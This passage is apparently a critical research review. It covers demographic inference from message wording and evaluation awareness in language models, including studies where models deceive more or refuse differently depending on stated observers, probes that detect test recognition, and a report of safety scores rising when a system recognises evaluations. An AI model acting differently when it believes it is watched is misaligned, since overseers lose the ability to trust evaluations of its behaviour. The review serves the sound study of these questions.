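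This is the best evidence so far that demographic cues affect answers through something researchers can find in the activations. There is weaker evidence that a model keeps separate estimates of gender, age and income, as the dashboard's display suggests. Yan and colleagues could remove one attribute's influence without disturbing others only in some models and for some attributes, which fits the 37% of unintended changes in Holmov and colleagues' experiment. When several cues appeared together, their internal signals largely added up, but their effects on the output did not.

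### One cue at a time

*What gives you away*, an online essay from August 2026, uses minimal pairs to find out which details of a message affect the probes. Its author wrote 48 neutral messages about travel, cooking, money and other ordinary topics, then changed one feature at a time to produce 520 pairs. The main tests used a three-billion-parameter Llama model and probes modeled on those of Chen and colleagues.

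| Edit | Effect on the probes' predictions |
|---|---|
| Adding one emoji | Gender changes in 15% of pairs, always from male to female; socioeconomic status changes in 25% |
| More complex grammar | Education tends to rise, in about 17% of pairs |
| All lowercase or no punctuation | Education falls in 7% |
| Typos | Education falls in 8% |
| Words about price | Socioeconomic status changes in 6 of 10 pairs with luxury words, such as "five-star", and 1 of 16 with budget words, such as "cheapest" |
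| Expanding contractions, or British for American spelling | Almost none |

Slang also shifted the readings for gender, socioeconomic status and mood. The emoji had the most distinctive effect on gender, even compared with what users disclosed about themselves. Moving it to the middle of the message preserved 89% of the effect, so the effect did not come mainly from the emoji's position near the final token.

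The average effect of an emoji was still modest. It moved the gender probe's score by 0.62 log-odds, compared with 0.035 for a random edit. A neutral message scored about 2.75, or a 94% chance of a male user, and subtracting 0.62 would lower that chance to 89%. An emoji of average effect would therefore change the predicted gender only if the message was already fairly close to the boundary.

Expanding contractions hardly changed any of the probes' readings, even though contractions carry a lot of weight on Biber's main dimension. If the probes simply measured how casual a message was, we might expect contractions to matter along with slang. The result therefore suggests that the probes measure something about the user beyond register, but only weakly, because one contraction is a small part of a register.

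The author also used activation patching to trace the cues through the network. For the pairs with the largest effects, the author copied activations from one version of the message to the other, one layer at a time, but only at the tokens both versions shared. The difference stayed mostly at the edited words in early layers, but in later layers it had spread to the shared tokens, including the final one, where the probe could detect it. This shift typically happened around layer 16 for emojis and self-disclosure and around layer 6 for contractions, although the effect of contractions was tiny.

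The pattern was similar in Gemma, OLMo and a larger Llama model. Across 50 combinations of edit and attribute, the ranking of effects in each model correlated with the original ranking at 0.88 to 0.92. This agreement is weaker confirmation if all four sets of probes learned from the same role-played conversations. For example, if GPT-3.5 gave its female characters more emojis, probes trained on its text would learn that association in every model, even if none of the models represented the user. Running Garg's words-only classifier on the 520 pairs would show how much of the pattern comes from the training text.

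In another demonstration, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence. Adding an emoji moved the probe's estimate of the user's gender from 88% male to 90% female, and the answer put more emphasis on anxiety and reassurance. Steering the activations back toward male while keeping the emoji removed that emphasis. The probe's score shifted about seven times as much as it did for an emoji on average, so this case was unusually strong.

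### The male default

The gender probe classified almost everyone as male. It gave a 99.6% probability that the user was male for "as a dad of three" and about 50% for "as a mum of three". A reader commenting on the essay suggested that this default might come from the probe rather than the model.

The author replied that the probes were trained on equal numbers of male and female users. That doesn't settle the matter, because training chose the constant b in the probe's score to suit long conversations written to reveal the user's gender. A single neutral message is very different, and the same constant could easily put it on the male side. The minimal pairs avoid this problem because subtracting one score from the other cancels b. The measured effect of an emoji can therefore be right even if the 94% for a neutral message is too high.

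The author also asked the model directly whether the user was male or female after one neutral message, and it answered male 78% of the time. The probe's figure in a further check was 85%. Holmov and colleagues, who trained their probes on the models' own answers, found that the average user in their data registered as male, European and middle-income in all three models. However, the models' confidence in these estimates was low, and the real chatbot users in that data may well have been mostly male. The models probably have some male default that the probe exaggerates.

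The probe scored "My husband and I" as more male than "My wife and I", although it scored "I have a husband" as female. Mentioning a brother or a male name had a similar effect. The probe therefore responds partly to gendered words about other people. We would expect this if its direction represented gender as a topic as well as the user's gender.

### Gender-associated wording and signed names

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested wording that earlier research associates with women or men, regardless of the writer's gender. They collected 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two ways. One version added hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), words such as "we" and "together", and expressive adjectives such as "lovely". The other was more direct and used "I" and neutral adjectives.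 People checked 60 of the rewritten requests and judged that 57 still asked for the same thing as the originals.

Four models generally gave simpler, more readable replies to the women-associated versions of requests, most clearly for emails and job applications. GPT-4's replies to these versions were also less formal. The replies did not differ in politeness, even though the women-associated versions were far more polite.

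Van Koevering and Field then added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. The name had no detectable effect on the replies, but the wording still affected them. Linear probes inside a small Llama model identified the type of wording with 98.8% accuracy but the gender of the name with only 71.7%.

These two scores differ partly because of how the researchers measured them. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in a request, which dilutes the effect of a name because it takes up only a token or two, while the altered wording can run through the whole request. GPT-4 had also inserted the gender-associated features deliberately, and Van Koevering and Field could find them with simple text searches, so a classifier that saw only the words would probably score very well on the wording too.

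The replies are better evidence, but they count against inferred gender as the cause of the difference. If a model wrote more simply because it inferred that the user was a woman, signing off with a woman's name should also have made its replies simpler. The name could have failed to do so if the model attributed it to someone else or barely registered its gender, but ordinary adaptation to register is a simpler explanation. For example, when one request began "Let's compose an email together", the model replied that it would be happy to help before offering a draft, whereas it answered the direct version with only the email.

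Van Koevering and Field argue that the models were not just mirroring the requests. They compared each property of a request, such as its formality, with the same property of the reply, and the request never explained more than about a third of the variation. But a model can adapt to a register without copying each of its properties. For instance, hedges in a request might lead to shorter words in the reply.

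If women use this wording more often, they could receive simpler drafts whether or not the model infers their gender. But the effect may be smaller in ordinary use than in the experiment, because GPT-4 put several features into each request. Of the real chatbot prompts examined, only 5.1% contained hedges and 0.66% contained tag questions.

### Stereotyped topics

What people talk about can also suggest who they are. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, point out that a model wrote the imaginary users in Chen and colleagues' data, and that its stereotypes were mostly what revealed who those users were. To separate stereotypes from stated facts, they built 14,000 conversations from templates. The user either stated an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status at the start or gave no such information. Over the next six rounds, the user discussed food,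 drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypical of some group.

They trained their probes only on the opening introductions and included a "no information" category. This avoids much of Garg's objection. A words-only classifier trained on sentences like "I am Asian" could not connect them with miso soup, but a language model might have learned the association in pretraining.

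After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on a Gemma model predicted an Asian user in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For a Llama model, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. When asked directly, with questions like "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Their responses to indirect requests revealed more. When a user who had discussed stereotypically Asian topics asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

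Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. The probe on Llama gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations whose topics were stereotypical of another gender. Steering toward the stated group largely corrected this, and by the end of the conversation that group was the model's most probable answer in more than 77% of cases. Steering toward "no information" did not work, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group more often in reply to indirect requests. The training examples for "no information" were introductions such as "Hello, I want to ask you some questions", so the direction may have represented a greeting rather than uncertainty about the user.

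Even these probes might detect the topic instead of the user. A simple control would be to test a user who wants to cook for a neighbor who loves miso soup. If the probe predicted an Asian user just as often, it would be responding to the food. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead traces which neurons lead a model from a user's interest in lifting weights to the word "Male", but leaves a fuller study of this circuit to later work.

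Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on stated or stereotypical cues transfer poorly to real conversations. With a Llama model, these probes had a macro F1 score of 0.99 on similar artificial prompts, but only 0.43 when predicting what the model would answer about real users. Probes trained on real conversations scored 0.70 on those conversations and 0.72 on the artificial prompts. A model's representation of a user's stated gender may therefore overlap only partly with its representation of a gender it has inferred.

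### Identity and factual answers

A user's identity should not change the answer to a factual question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*. They told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the user was, for example, a teenager, a Muslim or unemployed, and asked it questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Because they stated the identity explicitly, the experiment shows how models use information about identity, not whether they infer it from wording.

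Answer accuracy differed by up to 3.8% across 18 identities. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations to distinguish true answers from false ones, and these were 86 to 87% accurate for every identity. Relative to the average, answer accuracy varied about three times as much as probe accuracy. They conclude that identity affects which answer the model expresses but not its knowledge of the facts. This is plausible, but they averaged the results of the ten best probes, which would smooth out some variation, and the differences in answer accuracy were also small.

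Telling models to ignore the user's identity reduced the variation on TruthfulQA by only 11% on average across three models. Deleting irrelevant identity information from the prompt before the model answered reduced it by 77%. A large reduction is expected because the prompts become nearly identical without the identities, but deletion is still a practical fix when users state who they are. Deleting an identity that a model has inferred from grammar or an emoji is much harder.

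Some newer models respond to particular people as well as to groups. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that Claude models reported slightly less confidence in their own behavior and abilities when the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher. The models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning.

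## Behavior when the stated observer or the realism of a prompt changes

A prompt can state who is watching instead of leaving a model to infer it from the wording. Testers can also rewrite a prompt so that it looks less like a test. Both kinds of experiment measure what a model does, which a probe cannot, but the added sentence or the rewriting often changes something besides the stated observer or the prompt's realism.

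### Debates under five descriptions of the observer

In April 2026, Vinicius Covas and Jorge Alberto Hidalgo Toledo ran the 100 debates reported in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*. In each debate, four copies of GPT-5.2 spent ten rounds arguing about whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. All four received the same system prompt, which included a notice about who was watching. The notice had five versions, each used in 20 debates.

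Three versions stated that the debate was being observed, recorded and evaluated. The observers were university researchers in the first, unidentified in the second, and an automated AI auditing system in the third. The fourth version described the session as isolated and unmonitored. The fifth named university researchers as the intended audience but stated that nobody was observing or evaluating the agents.

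The main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The debt is the problem" has four distinct words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo calculated how much this ratio rose from the first round to the last, and they also measured message length.

| Notice | Average rise in type-token ratio (standard deviation) | Average message length |
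|---|---|---|
| Observed by university researchers | 24.9% (5.4) | 1,205 characters |
| Observed by someone unidentified | 24.2% (7.9) | 1,208 |
| Observed by an AI system | 22.2% (9.3) | 1,201 |
| Not observed | 20.6% (7.7) | 1,198 |
| Passive audience of researchers | 17.7% (8.0) | 1,239 |

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo conclude that observation makes the agents' vocabulary more varied, and that human observers have a stronger effect than an AI system. The averages fall in that order, but most of the gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance. A test across all five conditions found some difference (p = .031). After correction for comparing ten pairs, only the university-researcher and passive-audience conditions differed reliably from each other (p = .034).

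With 20 debates per condition and this much variation among them, two averages had to differ by about 7 points to pass the corrected test. The averages for observation by researchers and no observation differed by 4.3 points, and those for observation by researchers and by the AI system differed by 2.7. A larger study might find real differences, but this one offers only weak evidence for either. The evidence that GPT-5.2 responded to the meaning of the notice and not just to its keywords is also weak. It depends on the rise being smaller when the notice used the same vocabulary to deny any observation, and that difference was not reliable.

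The reported replication adds little evidence. In two runs of 20 debates per condition, three of the four repeated conditions had the same average in both runs to a tenth of a point (24.8%, 20.4% and 17.4%). Independent runs with this much variation would typically differ by one or two points. Three such matches are so unlikely that the runs may have shared data, or the averages may contain an error. In one passage, the paper also describes the AI-observer notice as a reworded version of the unobserved condition, so it is somewhat unclear what those agents read.

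The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat, so it would rise if the agents' messages grew shorter over the ten rounds. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo give only the average length for whole debates, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise is due to shorter messages.

The effect on length is much more reliable. Messages for the passive audience were longer than those in every other condition (p < .001), but only by about 3%, or roughly six words per message.

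### Stated observers and Bell's audience roles

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo see a parallel with Bell's theory of audience design, treating the evaluating researchers as addressees and the passive audience as auditors. Bell's ranking would place the passive audience between observation by researchers and no observation. In the vocabulary results, the passive audience came last, below no observation. That gap is not reliable either, so the results neither support nor refute Bell's ranking.

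The conditions also fit Bell's definitions poorly. The agents addressed one another in every debate, so the watching researchers were at most auditors, and perhaps only overhearers. Bell's roles don't depend on whether a listener is judging the speaker. Judging is closer to what Wertheim calls the fieldworker's social role.

The length effect fits audience design more easily, since people often explain more to outsiders. But the notice called the researchers the "intended audience", which is almost an instruction to write for them. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) avoids this problem. It reports that models adapted their syntax to actual conversational partners without being prompted to.

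Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also read the messages and report that observed agents used numbered lists and bold headings, while unobserved agents wrote flowing prose. This would be a clearer change of register than a shift in the type-token ratio, but they illustrate it with two excerpts from different rounds and give no counts.

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of prompt format on OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B. Exam-style framing lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds of characters, sometimes more than a thousand, with little or no consistent gain in accuracy. In code-repair tasks, the framing improved the layout of the answer but not the repair. Rubric headings in Urdu had similar effects.

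These effects are far larger than 3%, but the exam-style prompts also asked the model to show its work, while the real-use prompts asked for only the answer. Much of the difference could come simply from the model following these instructions.

### Turning role-play into requests for advice

In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried to make test prompts look like real use. They started with 371 role-play prompts, many of which gave the model a character with a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each prompt seven times as a short, conversational paragraph without labels or lists. The team then scored the rewrites by applying a linear probe to a Llama model's activations. Other researchers had trained the probe to separate tests from deployment. The team kept the rewrite that scored as most deployment-like, or the original if no rewrite scored higher.

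Six models answered both versions. AI judges compared each answer with an honest and a deceptive example, then labeled it honest, deceptive or a refusal. The table gives the number of answers with each label before and after rewriting.

| Model | Honest | Deceptive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 24 → 141 | 205 → 97 | 142 → 133 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 → 72 | 336 → 204 | 12 → 95 |
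| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 → 83 | 350 → 204 | 0 → 83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54 → 73 | 234 → 147 | 82 → 150 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21 → 50 | 342 → 258 | 7 → 62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49 → 54 | 291 → 281 | 31 → 36 |

On average, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the models are aware of evaluation and more prone to deception when a prompt resembles a test. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better in tests. This conclusion also doesn't fit their own remark that benchmark scores are optimistic upper bounds.

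The examples suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the rewrite also changed the model's role. One original prompt casts the model as an employee who missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and the model has to answer when the manager asks what happened. Claude blamed software problems, which the judge labeled deceptive. In the rewritten version, the user is the employee and asks what to tell the manager. The judge labeled Claude's answer honest.

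The rewriting made the prompt more natural, but it also changed the task from acting to giving advice. Delivering a character's lie deceives nobody, whereas recommending that lie as an adviser helps a real employee deceive a real manager. In Halliday's terms, the field and the tenor both changed. A model might therefore answer the two prompts differently even if it could not recognize tests.

Another rewrite changed the facts. The character in the original wants to spread false rumors about a co-worker, but the user in the rewrite wants to "subtly reinforce negative perceptions" of her work, and the word "false" no longer appears.

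The labels are also a problem. The judge was told to count answers that discuss honesty or deception as refusals, so advice to tell the truth, with reasons, could be labeled a refusal. Two people who checked 500 labels agreed closely with the judge, which shows that the labels were consistent, but not that "honest" meant the same thing for a line of dialogue as for a piece of advice.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) sets a stricter standard for equivalent requests. Two versions must ask for the same thing, be equally difficult, lead a typical safety-trained model to the same decision about complying, and get the same content from it if it complies. Xiong and colleagues checked by hand whether each of the 371 rewrites kept the original intent, which covers only the first requirement. A pair of requests fails at least the last requirement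 if one produces a character's lie and the other produces advice to a user, because the content differs.

The rewrites were also not very realistic by the researchers' own measure. The share of prompts that the probe classified as deployment-like rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, and it still classified the rest as tests. When the researchers altered sentences at random as a control, the share was 15.1%. They report only probe scores for this control, not the models' behavior, and random alterations would not have turned role-play into advice anyway.

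The larger models were more likely to switch from a deceptive answer to an honest one or a refusal on the prompts whose probe scores rose most. But the rewriting may simply have changed the task more in those prompts. Relying on a single probe is also risky. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) kept the evaluation wording fixed and varied only the deployment wording used to find a direction. Across four model sizes, the resulting statistic rose with model size under one deployment wording and fell under another.

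People ask chatbots to play characters, so a fairer experiment would rewrite each scene as a role-play request from a real user. If deceptive lines still became rarer, realism would be a much better explanation.

### Refusals when safety researchers will review the answer

Adding a statement to the system prompt can change the stated observer without changing the request itself. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) used this method in a study of 32,170 responses, with eight models in the first round and six in the next two. The added text said that this was an evaluation, that safety researchers would review the response, and that the response would be compared with behavior in deployment. The neutral alternative was "You are a helpful assistant."

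In the first round, Jonnalagadda tested eight models on 125 prompts in each of four areas: knowledge, math, safety and truthfulness. In the main comparison, the added text had no reliable effect on refusals in any of the 32 combinations of model and area. For Claude Opus 4.7 on safety prompts, the estimated effect was exactly zero.

A separate run recorded the models' reasoning and gave a very different result. The figures here are for safety prompts on which the model's reasoning never explicitly mentioned an evaluation, with or without the added text. The added text cut Opus's refusal rate from 58.5% to 24.6% on 65 such prompts, and raised Qwen3-235B's from 47.8% to 69.6% on 92.

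Selecting prompts by what the model wrote can bias a comparison, but for Opus it removed only 10 of 75 safety prompts, too few to explain the conflict. Jonnalagadda suggests that averaging across areas hid the effect in the main comparison, but this doesn't explain the conflict either because the estimate of zero comes from safety prompts alone. Opus's reasoning effort was set to the maximum in the run that recorded reasoning, so a difference in settings may be responsible. Qwen3's result was also unstable, since an earlier set of 62 prompts had shown a rise of less than 2 points.

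The third round gives better estimates because it was planned in advance and included every prompt, whatever the model wrote. The prompts came from a collection by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. On 297 alignment prompts per model, the full text lowered Opus's refusals by 6.7 points (95% interval 3.0 to 10.4) and raised Qwen3's by 5.4 (1.4 to 9.4). The other four models, each tested on 100 prompts, showed no reliable change. Refusals therefore still changed in opposite directions in Opus and Qwen3, but the effects were at most a quarter the size of the earlier ones.

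Jonnalagadda also tested each claim separately, and none of the 18 single-claim tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results therefore don't support one possible explanation for the opposite directions, that Qwen3 became cautious when it read that this was an evaluation, while Opus took the mention of deployment as a cue to comply as usual.

For Opus, the three separate effects added up to −7.7 points, close to the −6.7 for the full text. For Qwen3, they added up to 5.1, compared with 5.4 for the full text. Jonnalagadda calls this "additive-compatible", meaning that each claim may contribute a little. But the uncertainty about the gap between the sum and the full effect is roughly as large as the full effect, so the data also fit the possibility that the claims work mainly in combination.

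*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, Jonnalagadda's summary for a general audience, opens by saying that Opus becomes about 34 points less likely to refuse when told that safety researchers will review its response. This overstates the finding. The figure comes from the run with 65 prompts, where the text that mentioned the reviewers also made two other claims. The claim about reviewers had no detectable effect by itself.

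### Remarks about being tested

The first round also tested whether models refuse more because they have written that they are being tested. With the added text, Qwen3 mentioned a test in its reasoning in 45% of responses, up from 7%. In the first set of safety prompts, refusals rose 22 percentage points more where such remarks appeared than where they did not. In a second set, which Jonnalagadda planned in advance to check this result, the difference was −1.7 points, or effectively zero. Qwen3 therefore mentioned tests more often and refused more often, but there was no clear link between the two.

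*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found a small link between refusals and remarks about being tested in another Qwen model by cutting the model's reasoning just before such a remark and letting it continue. Keeping a remark about a safety test raised refusals by 3.9 points compared with cutting it. Keeping a remark about a capability test raised them by 0.8 points, which could be chance. The model often brought up testing again after the cut, so the true effects may be larger.

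The second round compared existing prompts from Apollo's collection, which labels each one as an evaluation or as ordinary use. All six models refused more of the evaluation prompts, by 7.5 to 13 points, and five of the six differences remained significant after correction. The added text had almost no effect on this mixed set. But about half of the evaluation prompts tested alignment, and such prompts may give a model more reason to refuse whether or not it recognizes a test. Jonnalagadda acknowledges that the labels can't separate the effect of recognizing a test from the effects of topic, format or other features of the prompts.

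### The same request, described as a test or as real

Telling a model that it is being evaluated can make it more careful even if it doesn't treat tests differently from real use. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, with and without added statements. The models complied with 18.0% of the requests when nothing was added, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real.

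Both statements lowered compliance, perhaps because both suggest that the answer matters. If models were behaving well only for the testers, the second statement should have raised compliance. A study with only the grader statement would have seemed to show that models behave differently in tests than in real use. Jonnalagadda's first round included a statement that the conversation was ordinary customer use, but the main refusal results compare only the evaluation text with the neutral prompt.

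In the cleanest comparison of this kind, Burnat and Davidson described each request as part of an internal safety evaluation, as sent by a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They also wrote two versions of each request to measure the effect of ordinary rewording. The tuned OLMo 3 model refused 59.3% of the time under the evaluation description, 55.0% under the live one and 47.5% under the standalone one. The difference between the evaluation and live rates could be due to chance. By contrast, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused about 20 percentage points less often under the evaluation description than under the live one.

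These results are preliminary because they come from only 20 requests. They also depend on how the responses are scored. When a second AI judge classified the same responses by whether they contained unsafe material, most of the differences between models disappeared. Nayan and colleagues' results also varied with the scoring method. An AI judge found 21 significant effects among 140 comparisons, while a keyword search found one.

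Judges can also react to a description of the stakes. *Context Over Content* (2026) told three AI judges that high safety scores would lead to wider deployment of the models. The judges mostly became more lenient, in one case by 9.8 percentage points, although the expected result was stricter scoring. Burnat and Davidson avoided this risk by removing the description of the situation before the judge saw the response.

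Researchers can tell a model who is observing it without changing the request, which shows fairly cleanly whether the model reacts to what it is told. But most tests don't tell the model that it is being tested, and a model that reacts when told may not react to a test it has to recognize. Rewriting a prompt to be more realistic can test the effect of recognition, but only if the task stays the same.

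When a system recognizes a test unprompted, it is hard to isolate the effect of that recognition on its behavior. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) reports that a basic memory module made an AI system 2.55 times as likely to recognize an evaluation and raised its safety score by 28.2%. Memory could have improved the score in other ways, so recognition may not have caused the increase.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by presenting real users' requests both in plain form and in a test-like layout. Each version would come with a statement that it is a test, a statement that it is real, or no statement. If the layout changes whether the model refuses because the model infers from it that it is being tested, a believable statement about the situation should reduce the layout's effect. If the layout has the same effect whatever the statement, the model is either responding to the layout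 itself or not believing the statement.

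## Probes for evaluation and the problem of prompt format

Researchers can measure whether a model recognizes an unannounced test either by asking it directly or by training a probe on its activations. Either way, they need a set of test prompts and a set of real requests, and the two sets usually differ in layout and source as well as purpose.

### Asking models whether a transcript is a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from deployment. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* gives the results as an AUROC of about 0.83 for the best models and about 0.92 for people.

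On ordinary chats, people had a much smaller lead. Nayan and colleagues quote AUROCs of 0.819 for people and 0.789 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude got slightly more yes-or-no answers right (77% against 75%). The best of the 37 open models they tested themselves reached an AUROC of 0.714, and models with two billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, list some of the cues that Needham and colleagues identified, including vocabulary typical of evaluations, tools for submitting an answer, and unusually formal exchanges. They also point out that a question such as "Does this look like a test?" may itself introduce the idea of a test, so the answer does not show what the model would have detected without being asked.

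### From contrast pairs to a score

Nguyen and colleagues therefore looked for the distinction in the activations of Llama 3.3, a tuned model with 70 billion parameters. They began with 203 questions about whether the model knows it is being evaluated, each with "Yes" and "No" as lettered choices. They ran every question through the model twice, once followed by the letter for "Yes" and once by the letter for "No", and recorded the activations at the answer. "Yes" was choice A in half of the questions, so the effect of the letters should cancel out. They then subtracted the mean "No" activation from the mean "Yes" activation and scaled the result to a length of 1, which gave them a direction v.

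To score a new prompt with T tokens, they computed how far each token's activations point along v and took the average:

score = (v · h₁ + v · h₂ + … + v · h_T) / T

The probe classifies a prompt as a test if its score falls on one side of a cutoff. Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer and cutoff that worked best on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half from tests and half from real users. At layer 23 of 80, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on these prompts, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation and was not just relying on spurious correlations.

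Another of their results makes this less convincing. They also built a direction from simple factual claims, such as "Cells are the complex units of life", which the model had to mark as true or false. These claims have nothing to do with being tested, yet the direction separated tests from real requests with an AUROC of 0.795. A direction can therefore score almost as well on these prompts without any information about evaluation. The two directions may share a representation of correct answers, or of something else about multiple-choice questions.

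The format of the prompts helps explain this, because the tests in the SAD data are multiple-choice questions and the real requests are free-form. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Valentin Noël trained a surface baseline on the same 400 prompts, and it separated the tests from the real requests by counting words, with an AUROC of 0.993. This score isn't directly comparable with the probe's, because the baseline learned from labeled SAD prompts and the probe did not. But it means that any direction related to layout or source can score well.

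The probe's mistakes also suggest that it responds to exam-like wording. It misclassified some real requests that resemble benchmark problems, such as one asking for the three least common values in a list. Steering with the direction had little effect on the model's behavior.

### Model size and layer depth

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It reports that evaluation awareness grows with model size according to a power law, which would allow researchers to forecast it in larger models.

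The study measured evaluation awareness as the distance between 0.5 and the AUROC at a model's best layer. On this measure, a probe that ranks every real request as more test-like than every test gets the maximum score, because an AUROC of 0 is as far from 0.5 as 1 is. The study also left the Qwen family out of its main analysis. Qwen scores did not rise with model size, and other researchers had reported that Qwen models had seen benchmark material in training.

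Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested six sizes of Qwen, three of Gemma and two of Llama. In the table, depth is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end. The last column gives the share of SAD prompts that the model classified correctly when asked.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Depth | Correct when asked |
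|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
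| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

As model size increases, the scores rise and fall within the Qwen family and decline within Gemma, so neither follows a simple power law. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorized the SAD prompts. None could reproduce the missing ends of questions, and the prompts were less predictable to all of them than similar material. Simple memorization is therefore a poor explanation for the Qwen results.

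Manek's main finding is that the best layer moves from late in the network to early as models grow. He cautiously suggests that small models may rely on local cues, while large ones encode the distinction more abstractly and make it available sooner. The most extreme case, a depth of 0.02 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, is evidence against this explanation. That depth is the first of the model's 48 layers, and Manek recorded activations at the entrance to each layer. A token's activations there contain nothing about the words around it, so the average score of a prompt is just a weighted word count.

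The sign of the effect is also odd. Manek's probe points from "deployment" toward "evaluation", but he treated real requests as the class that should score higher. As he describes the calculation, an AUROC above 0.5 means that real requests tended to score further toward "evaluation" than the tests did. Manek warns against interpreting the sign, because he built the direction from single answer tokens but averaged the scores over whole prompts. That explanation is reasonable, but if the sign can't be interpreted, it is hard to say that the direction represents being tested.

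Noël reanalyzed both studies. In Manek's study, the AUROC is nearly the same at many layers, so small changes in the prompts can change which layer scores highest. Resampling the prompts typically moved the best layer across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%. The trend with depth may be real, but this measure can't establish it. Chaudhary and colleagues' result held up better. Large models have more layers to choose from, which inflates their best score, but correcting for this only lowered the correlation between score and size from 0.60 to 0.56.

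### Different wordings, different trends

That correction doesn't address the choice of contrast prompts. To measure the effect of that choice, Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and added the same tasks to each. He built a direction from every pair and scored it on the SAD prompts in four Qwen models, using Chaudhary and colleagues' measure. The three directions in the table use the same description of a test, a trial watched by human supervisors, and differ only in the description of ordinary use.

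| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Of the 36 pairs, 21 had positive correlations and 15 had negative ones. A strong correlation can easily arise by chance with only four models, but the trends were fairly stable. When Noël split the SAD prompts in half and calculated each pair's trend in each half, the two sets of trends correlated at 0.78. Positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores.

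This is less surprising if we think of "deployment" as many situations. A private chat and an agent's job differ in participants, channel and purpose, so subtracting each from the same test gives a different direction. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When Noël kept the descriptions and changed the tasks, the similarity was 0.9995. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the descriptions, and the rest was mostly specific to individual descriptions.

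To test how well a meaningless direction can score, Noël also randomly swapped which answer counted as "Yes" in the yes-or-no questions Manek had used. The resulting directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values for four Qwen models. Some models still beat this control, but which ones did depended on whether the text went into the system prompt or the user's message.

A score from one pair of descriptions is therefore poor evidence that one model is more aware of evaluation than another. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking would take about nine or ten pairs, if models differ as much as the published scores imply. His main experiment covers only small models, and it doesn't show that models fail to represent tests.

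### Before and after fine-tuning

If learning to predict text is enough to teach a model to distinguish tests from other situations, base models should do so before assistant training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested this with Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from several stages of training.

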